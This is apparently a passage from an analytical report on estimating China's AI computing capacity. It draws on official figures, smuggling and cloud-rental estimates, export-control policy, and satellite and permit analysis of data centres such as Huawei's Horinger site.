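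ChinaTalk's overall range runs almost exactly from the sum of the four lowest figures to the sum of the four highest. If the four errors are independent, they are unlikely to all reach the same extreme, so the range may be too wide. However, the figures for smuggling and rentals rest on guesses about how much has gone undetected, which could be wrong. *A Demand-Side Analysis*, by a second ChinaTalk analyst, starts instead from the computing capacity that Chinese models need for training and serving users, and also reaches about 2.8 million. The analyst calls this estimate the less precise of the two and warns that both could be wrong.

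The total of 2.8 million H100e would be about 14% of the world's stock, well above Epoch AI's 5%. The two figures are compatible, since the 5% covers only chips that Chinese companies bought openly from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a third figure, about 10%, based on customs records and Chinese production since 2022. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

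A national total is too rough to reveal a single project. Running at 40% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about 29 days. Yet they would make up less than 2% of ChinaTalk's total, which could be off by a million or more.

### China's official figure

China's government publishes its own total. On 23 August 2025 Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, told a conference in the city of Datong that the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 788 exaFLOPS by the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. The report of the speech does not give the number format, but Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels the figure as 16-bit. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 of these operations per second, so the figure corresponds to:

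788 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 796,000 H100e

The figure is the combined peak speed of AI hardware in China. It does not measure how much the hardware is used, and the ministry has not published a list of the chips, owners or sites it covers.

The official figure looks too low compared with ChinaTalk's calculation. Legal imports had reached about 460,000 H100e by June 2025. If half of that year's smuggled chips had arrived by then, smuggling had added about 300,000 more. Together, these nearly equal the official figure, before counting any Chinese-made chips. The ministry may have missed smuggled chips or private data centres, and may have left out chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on.

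By the end of 2025, the official figure and ChinaTalk's estimate were much closer. The National Data Administration, another Chinese agency, reported 1,590 exaFLOPS and specified that this was a 16-bit figure, which corresponds to about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate, excluding rentals abroad, is 1.8 million. China is unlikely to have doubled its capacity in six months, since the official figure had grown by only 5% in the previous quarter. Some of the increase probably came from officials counting more sites or counting them differently.

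| Date | Official AI capacity (exaFLOPS) | Number format | Nominal H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Not stated, probably 32-bit | Not comparable |
| March 2025 | 748 | Not stated, probably 16-bit | 756,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 16-bit, according to Tao | 796,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 16-bit | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Not stated, probably 16-bit | 2.2 million |

The jump in China's reported AI computing capacity at the start of 2025 is almost certainly due to a change of unit. Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the ministry's figure for the end of 2024 as 90 exaFLOPS, and Digital China Summit (2025) gives 748 for the following quarter. Nobody could have built that much capacity in three months, but many AI chips run 16-bit operations at least eight times as fast as 32-bit ones, so a switch from counting 32-bit operations to counting 16-bit ones could explain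 the increase. The smaller figure also fits MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which aimed for just over 100 exaFLOPS of AI capacity by 2025.

How a total is defined can matter as much as its units. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, published two 2023 totals for all kinds of computing. It counted 230 exaFLOPS in data centres and 435 exaFLOPS when it added up six years of server shipments.

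A careless comparison can produce a much larger gap. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared an official total of 1,882 exaFLOPS with China's entries in the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses a more demanding number format, and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best machines. The Star notes that the official total would be only 120 to 230 exaFLOPS in the ranking's format. The United States publishes no national figure, so foreign governments also have to estimate American capacity from company accounts.

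CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) reports that by June 2026 China had 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 chips each, ten more than at the end of 2025. Each could probably train a model above the European Union's threshold within a few months, even with chips much slower than the H100. China's industry ministry did not say where the facilities are or who uses them.

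### What licences and customs records tell Washington

The US government can see more than outside analysts because some exporters need its permission. A company applying for a licence must tell the Commerce Department what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what purpose. Officials can investigate the buyer first and visit the site later to check whether the chips are there. Visits in China require the Chinese government's cooperation.

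American officials can use export licences to identify companies able to train frontier models. Washington now allows some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Licences reportedly limit each customer to 75,000 chips (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so a customer with the full allowance could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days.

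American officials know much less about exports that don't need a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world. It would also have required data-centre companies to track and regularly report where they had put their advanced chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The Trump administration reversed the restrictions that May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). American officials therefore never received the regular reports on chips in third countries that the rule would have provided.

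Washington has also asked other governments for help. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia has many new data centres, and American officials feared that some of the chips were ending up in China.

Customs data can be badly misleading. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but accounts for only 3% of recorded world chip imports. Most of the rest arrive inside servers, phones and other products, which customs officers record under different headings. Analysts tracking AI chips therefore have to look at trade in servers as well.

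Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal a problem that neither set shows alone. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. That amount would buy around 180,000 H100 equivalents at about $17,700 each, the average price in the largest alleged smuggling case. The gap is weaker evidence than a seized shipment, because gaps also arise when countries value goods differently or disagree about where a product in transit came from.

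### How large smuggling is

In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the AI capacity inside China. It is well above ChinaTalk's 452,000, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more of Nvidia's newest chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

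These estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted part of the CNAS model but also added a second calculation. One of Epoch AI's two calculations starts from the nearly 300,000 H100e allegedly diverted, according to court cases and press investigations, and allows for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate is 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each is likely to sell, which gives a central estimate of 700,000.

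The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators have detected. Epoch AI assumes it lies between 10% and 80%, and the estimated total varies by a factor of eight across that range. New evidence can also change an estimate abruptly. ChinaTalk raised its central figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors revealed a single alleged scheme worth over $2 billion.

Public records in China show only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These records are still valuable because they identify the buyers, while the larger estimates include almost no information about who ended up with the chips. Most of the buyers identified have ties to the government and the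 defence industry.

Nvidia has now publicly acknowledged that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres or cloud companies. Huang blamed this complicated supply chain and said the diversion happened among Nvidia's customers' customers' customers.

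Nvidia says it has obeyed US export law and never knowingly diverted its products. Huang said the company had found no proof that its customer Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator, had smuggled chips to China, but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after it could not complete some shipment inspections.

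Senators were not satisfied. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang had earlier sworn there was no evidence of smuggling and claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang gave no number, so his testimony does not narrow the estimates, but it weakens the argument that a manufacturer's own sales checks are enough to show where its chips are.

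### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say in chip sales to rival countries. Both bills have bipartisan support. The Korea Times reports that both were still before Congress in December 2026.

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

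greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but only someone who has extracted its secret key can make it seem closer.

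A chip without an internet connection cannot reply. Officials could infer from the missing reply that something might be wrong, but they wouldn't know where to look, and some owners disconnect their machines for ordinary security reasons. The method also can't identify who is using the chip. It would be most useful for noticing that a large group of chips had left the data centre that bought them.

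Nvidia has opposed building remote off switches into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Such features could also hurt its sales abroad. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. A system that only measures location is less intrusive than a remote switch, but foreign buyers may not trust that it does nothing else.

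Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate that the company would use tracking software called Fleet Intelligence against smuggling, appoint a new chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. The software will do little to stop smuggling if a chip's owner can choose not to run it.

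### Renting chips in another country

A developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia or Virginia by logging in over the internet. This leaves no customs record because no chip crosses a border. Chinese buyers cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that renting them is legal under current US law. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At about 2.5 H100e each, these chips could complete a training run at the EU threshold in about four days.

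King estimated upper and lower limits for how much American computing capacity Chinese companies rent. The upper limit starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that leading American developers use leaves about 11 million, and examining the smaller buyers more closely reduces this to 9 million. Chinese companies would reach that figure only if they rented every available chip. The lower limit, 670,000, is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported.

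King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower limit, if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million is somewhat higher because it allows for undiscovered deals. Either figure would make rentals one of the largest sources of computing capacity for Chinese developers.

It is less clear what Chinese companies use rented chips for. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems too cautious, since a developer can copy its data to the foreign site once and train there. It would still be hard to combine all the rented chips in one run, because of the distance between sites.

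Cloud companies could settle much of this uncertainty, since they know whom they bill. But when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves firms based in China, none would say. King is not aware of any provider that shares this figure with the public or the US government. Even the providers' records may be incomplete, because a customer can resell capacity or sign up through a subsidiary in a third country.

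### Rules for identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would require providers to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department has not put the rule into force.

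The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the Commerce Department control remote use of advanced chips much as it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips freely when King wrote in May. At the December hearing the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained about reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

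Cloud companies have objected to identity checks on grounds of cost and competition. They say foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States, leaving American officials knowing less than before. This argument is strongest for small customers, who can easily switch, and weaker for a customer that needs 50,000 advanced chips, because few companies can supply that many and American companies design nearly all of those chips.

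Privacy advocates object to how much personal information providers would have to gather. A rule that covered every foreign account would apply to students, journalists and dissidents who rent a single server, and a database of their identities would attract hackers and government investigators. ChinaTalk supports identity checks but accepts that lawmakers need to limit the intrusion.

Applying a rule only to customers who rent more than, say, 1,000 H100e at a time would address much of the privacy objection. It would exclude nearly all individuals and still cover anyone training a frontier model. Training on 1,000 H100e would take almost five months to reach the EU's compute threshold. Providers would have to count accounts with the same owner together, because a developer could otherwise stay below the limit by splitting its order.

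For tracking purposes, identity checks are more useful than a ban on rentals. When a Chinese company rents chips from an American provider, American officials can question the provider. If a ban drove the company to smuggled or Chinese-made chips, it might have less computing capacity, but officials would find it harder to learn what it had.

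## What satellite images and building permits show

AI chips have to be housed in buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. Much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. In the United States, companies usually need permits to install it, and local governments often put these permits online. Epoch AI combines both kinds of evidence in a public map of AI data centres. By the end of November 2026, the map covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, meaning the power available to the computing hardware alone.

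### Finding and recognising a data centre

Most searches begin with a written source. Epoch AI finds leads in company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases. It first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. Its researchers knew only that some of them were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the area for freshly cleared land. There they found large buildings and recognised the design from an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The researchers have also found sites by chance, coming across some belonging to Amazon and Microsoft while looking for a section of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

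From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by three kinds of equipment that appear together:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
- backup generators, which stand in rows beside the building and usually burn diesel
- a substation, which in the United States is an open grey slab with boxes and cables, but in China is often inside a building with only the cables visible

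The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. It recommends images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Epoch AI prefers 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. Getting images that sharp usually means buying them from a commercial supplier. The European Union's free Sentinel-2 images, with pixels 10 metres wide, are too coarse to show fans but do show when builders clear the land and put on a roof.

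Permits can reveal a company's plans before there is anything to photograph. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit that lists the number and power of its generators. The application often also includes blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Site Selection (2025) describes how Business Insider requested these permits under public-records laws and used them to make an interactive map of American data centres. But generators are an imperfect guide to a site's size, because some of the largest AI data centres have much less backup power than they need at full load.

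### From fans to chips

Once the researchers know what equipment a site has, they estimate how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. It then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

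total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Epoch AI accounts for the rest of the building with a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), and uses the lower figure for companies such as Google and Amazon.

Two more formulas convert the power into computing capacity:

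number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other hardware)

H100e = number of chips × speed of one chip relative to an H100

For Nvidia's recent servers the overhead for other hardware is about 1.74. Suppose a building has 100 megawatts of IT power and is full of Nvidia B200 chips, which draw up to 1,200 watts each and are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100:

100,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 47,900 chips

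47,900 × 2.5 ≈ 120,000 H100e

Companies sometimes announce which chips they have installed. More often, Epoch AI has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess can greatly change the estimate of the building's computing power. If the same building held Nvidia's slower H20 chips, it would have only about 19,000 H100e.

### The Omaha check

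Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good test of the first step. On a satellite image of one building, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document separately listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

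144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this only confirms that the model can estimate cooling capacity from fans. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at 79 megawatts, little more than a third of the cooling figure. The formula would have given at least 175 megawatts, assuming an overhead of at most 1.2. The researchers presumably had other evidence for the lower number, such as signs that Google had installed spare towers. Someone with only the image could have overestimated the computing hardware by a factor of two.

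### How large the errors are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs it. In practice, Epoch AI has seen smaller errors. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity. In cases where it could only compare them with another figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

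Those results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers adjusted it after seeing larger errors on the same data. A fairer guide is their estimate that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts.

Combining several sources can give a better estimate. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of the total power per building, based on reported figures, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147.

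Their most instructive mistake was at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. An evaporative tower removes far more heat than a dry unit of similar size, because turning water into vapour absorbs a lot of energy. The model therefore gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was so unrealistic for a building of that size that it alerted them to the problem. Confusing two types of equipment with more similar capacities could easily go unnoticed.

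Estimates of computing capacity can be further off than estimates of power. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, in northern China, had about 130,000 H100e. By mid-July, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gave only 32,000 for the same six buildings and assumed that they contained H20 chips. The type of chip makes a large difference at other sites too, as the following figures from Epoch AI's map show. Some come from its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger*, which cover two sites in Inner Mongolia, also in northern China.

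| Site | Likely chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google's TPUs | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| VNET Ulanqab, China | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

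Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same amount of power, but Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has two and a half times as much computing capacity. Someone who knew the power of both sites but not their chips could not have told which had more computing capacity.

### How much of the world the map covers

Epoch AI's map covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched on 4 November 2025. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, a share it gave as about 15%. The map covered 75 sites by early August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. By mid-September it covered 86, which held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

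Coverage was 46% on 3 December. It had risen by only two points, although the map had gained 13 sites by the end of November, probably because many of the new sites were small and the world's stock of chips was also growing. The rise is small compared with the 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of that uncertainty comes from the world total, which Epoch AI takes from its estimates of chip sales.

Coverage is also very uneven. Only three of the 86 sites in September were in China. Globaïa, which turned the data into an interactive chart called *The Build-out*, attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify and warns against using the site counts to judge where computing takes place. China's industry ministry had reported 52 AI facilities with more than 10,000 chips each by June.

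Epoch AI did not give a number for China in its November summary of the map. Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100 equivalents, around 13% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated were in China at the end of 2025. The real share is probably lower, since China has added chips since then.

The gap exists partly because permits are harder to get outside the United States. Publication varies between local governments within the United States, and much more between countries. Without permits, it is difficult to learn how large a site will become or who owns it, especially before construction starts. Epoch AI tries to compensate by including sites abroad that are smaller than its usual minimum of about 100 megawatts.

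Another reason is that the search starts with news and company statements, so it is more likely to find sites whose owners want attention. Huawei announced its plans for Horinger, and VNET, a Chinese data-centre company, publicised the signing ceremony for its Ulanqab campus. Both sites were already publicly known when analysts began to measure them. A Chinese data centre that no company or newspaper had mentioned would be much harder to find, even if it were visible in satellite images.

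### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI's most detailed study of a Chinese site, published on 6 November 2026, covers a Huawei campus at Horinger, near the city of Hohhot. Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The western and southern zones later received the dense cooling that AI chips need, but the northern one did not, so the researchers left it out of their estimate.

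Analysts dated the opening of each building from details in the satellite images. Satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears. Parked cars and vapour above the cooling towers also suggest that a building is in use, while a crane over the roof suggests that it is not yet fully running.

| Date | Evidence | Running total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
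| June 2025 | Building 1 finished, with fans turning | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 finished, with fans turning and cars outside | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 finished, with fans turning | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice that Building 2 was complete, plus three months to install servers | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 under construction | 141,000 |

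The researchers measured the cooling equipment at four buildings, one of which had not yet opened, and estimated 286 megawatts. They compared this with estimates from the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts), according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. They also assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, a figure reported for the whole Horinger district. That reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217, almost exactly their forecast for when the fourth building opens. The occupancy figure relies entirely on a report from the ground because an image cannot show whether a rack is full.

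The three open buildings have about 170 megawatts of IT power. From Huawei's chip sales, the researchers inferred that they contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. According to Huawei's own specifications, the 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed, so the newer chips account for nearly all of the 81,000 H100e. Allowing only for the usual error in the power estimate, the true total could be anywhere from 58,000 to 113,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $6.4 billion by multiplying the power by a standard price, so the figure is weak evidence of what Huawei spent.

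At 81,000 H100e, Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest by that measure. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to nearly 1.5 million H100e, which lowered the proportion to about 5.5%.

### What one site shows about a country

Horinger is good evidence that Huawei can build and run a large AI data centre with its own chips. Earlier buildings there took about two years from the first work on the shell to full operation, which gives an idea of the pace. Running at 40% of peak speed, the site's 81,000 H100e could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about 18 days. Huawei's chips might need longer in practice, and the run would have to use all three buildings together.

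The comparison with Colossus 2 is much weaker evidence about China as a whole. Horinger has only about 3% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies could use, including chips rented abroad. VNET's Ulanqab campus, also on the map, is larger, with about 123,000 H100e. A country with many medium-sized data centres could have a great deal of computing capacity without any site near the top of a ranking. That capacity would be less convenient for a single very large training run, but it could still serve users, run experiments and train several smaller models at once.

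Xataka concludes from the study that China has enough electricity for AI but not enough good chips. It cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same power, so a Chinese site would have only 40% of the computing capacity of an American one with the same power supply. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger and Colossus 2 give almost exactly the same ratio.

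Empty racks in one data centre could not establish a national chip shortage, and some are normal in a new building. The chip supply is stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that the most advanced stable production process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at over 93% of capacity. China can therefore put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than its factories can make the chips to fill it. A large new building in a satellite image may stay partly empty for some time, so an analyst who assumed it was full would overestimate China's computing capacity.

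### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists applied similar methods to the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates and to xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis. The images did not always match company announcements, and the federation advises against relying on official timelines or permits alone. The study is not fully independent of Epoch AI's work because its author had contributed to the map and used some of the same information.

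The study also responds to a sceptical argument from late 2024 by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who have both worked on tracking compute. They argued that satellite images are of limited use for following the spread of computing power, because it is hard to see how many chips a site has, which type they are, or how much power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show chips but considers them useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Two years on, both sides look partly right. Epoch AI can now estimate power fairly well at sites with visible cooling, but the fourfold revision at Zhangbei shows that estimates can still depend heavily on a guess about the chips.

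Thermal cameras can help show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, published aerial images of 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. Thermal images indicated that 33 of the 35 were giving off heat. Anyone relying on the permit record alone would have badly underestimated the site's power supply.

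Epoch AI sometimes uses drones with thermal cameras to find out when a site has started operating and what cooling it uses. Someone has to fly the drone nearby, which is much easier in Tennessee than in Inner Mongolia. Thermal satellites can image sites anywhere, but the American government's Landsat satellites record heat in pixels about 100 metres wide. Their images might show that a large building is warm, but not which of its cooling units are working.

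For sites in China, analysts have to rely on smaller clues. In an image of Zhangbei from December 2025, the researchers noticed snow in the fan openings of some cooling units. Warm air from a working unit would have melted it, so those units were probably off while others did the cooling. The snow is evidence only for the day of the image, though, and Epoch AI had just two high-resolution images of the site. When Globaïa charts a site's growth, it draws a straight line between observations, so a building that opened in June may seem to have filled up gradually until November.

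### The dataset of 500 AI supercomputers

Before Epoch AI began measuring cooling equipment, its researchers compiled what companies and governments said about their machines. Pilz and colleagues collected data on over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, mainly from public statements and news reports. Their dataset includes smaller machines than the map does, many of them at universities and government laboratories. It also goes back further, since the map concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later.

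The older dataset is therefore better for long-term trends. Companies' share of its computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's summary as quoted by Human Progress. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. China's share is well above what one would expect from the three sites on the September map, which suggests that the estimate of China's share depends heavily on the method.

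Neither share reliably measures the two countries' real capacity. A dataset of public statements will underrepresent any owner that says little, and governments have more reason than most to keep quiet. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* rates how likely it is that each machine exists roughly as described, but the public version leaves out the identities of clusters in China and Hong Kong. Other researchers cannot easily match those entries to buildings on a satellite image, so they have to trust the original assessment.

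### Small sites and hidden cooling

The map is least complete for sites below 100 megawatts, which rarely make the news but together could hold a significant share of the world's chips. The Federation of American Scientists also focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities and have no distinctive equipment outside. Both groups could therefore miss a site big enough for a training run at the European Union's threshold.

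Some large buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's cooling model cannot yet handle this design. The researchers expect this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. That would make new sites easier to measure, but not existing ones. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too, and substations may also be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

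At a data centre in Atlanta that xAI shares with other tenants, the visible cooling serves all of them, so it doesn't show how many chips xAI has. Epoch AI knows that xAI has 11,000 H100s there, along with about 1,400 older chips, only because Business Insider found documents submitted to a local development agency. In Melbourne, the data-centre company Firmus had put 53 cooling units on a roof by May 2026, more than its announced 18,400 Nvidia chips would need, according to site notes reproduced by Globaïa (2026). The extra units may be for a later expansion or for unannounced chips. Epoch AI counts only the announced chips.

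### Who uses the chips, and for what

Ownership of a building is usually easy to establish in the United States, but knowing the owner does not establish who runs models inside. Epoch AI marks its judgements about owners and users as confident, likely or speculative. It is confident that Google owns the chips at Omaha, but marks Google DeepMind as a speculative user of them. At Ulanqab, it marks ByteDance as speculative both as owner and as user of the chips. VNET has described the Ulanqab campus as suited to large language models and to training them, which suggests the kind of customer it is intended for but does not identify one.

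Even when a site's user is confirmed, the site may serve many purposes. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that companies can divide a data centre among several users or run many jobs on it at once, so its full capacity is only an upper limit on what goes into any one model. Average power use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Lower power use could mean that half the chips are idle or not yet installed. The cooling fans also turn the same way whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running a military simulation.

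## What intelligence agencies have found and missed

Intelligence agencies have the money and legal authority to seek information from employees, intercepted messages and bank records. These might reveal who is using a data centre's chips and why, which satellite images rarely show. The agencies publish so little that outsiders have to judge their work on AI from short public assessments, complaints in Congress and a few cases that became news.

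### How agencies collect on foreign AI

Agencies recruit human sources, such as an engineer who can describe an unreleased model or a laboratory's true budget. Recruiting them is especially difficult in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. In May 2025 the CIA posted videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to contact the agency, which suggests it still wanted more sources there.

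Agencies also intercept communications and break into computer networks. In 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, using documents leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. With similar access to an AI laboratory, an agency could read the staff's messages about a training run while it was under way.

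Financial records can show who pays for a project. Since January 2025, American investors have had to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese AI developers, and they cannot invest in those that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Such records would probably not have revealed DeepSeek, because a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, founded and funded it.

Much of the rest comes from open sources, including the papers, company websites and job adverts that university researchers also read. An agency can combine these with secret material. For example, it might see signs of a new data centre in a job advert, then confirm them with an intercepted invoice.

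Officials keep most of their findings secret to protect their sources and methods. If Washington announced that a Chinese laboratory had finished a training run last week, the laboratory would start looking for the leak. Outsiders therefore see only what officials declassify, what someone leaks and what comes up in hearings. This probably makes the agencies look worse than they are, since politicians publicly complain about failures while successes stay classified.

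### What the public assessments contain

The US director of national intelligence publishes an unclassified annual threat assessment on behalf of all the country's intelligence agencies. In the 2025 edition, the agencies wrote that China wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, as Dawn reported. They also expected the Chinese military to use language models to spread disinformation and described Russia's use of AI against drones.

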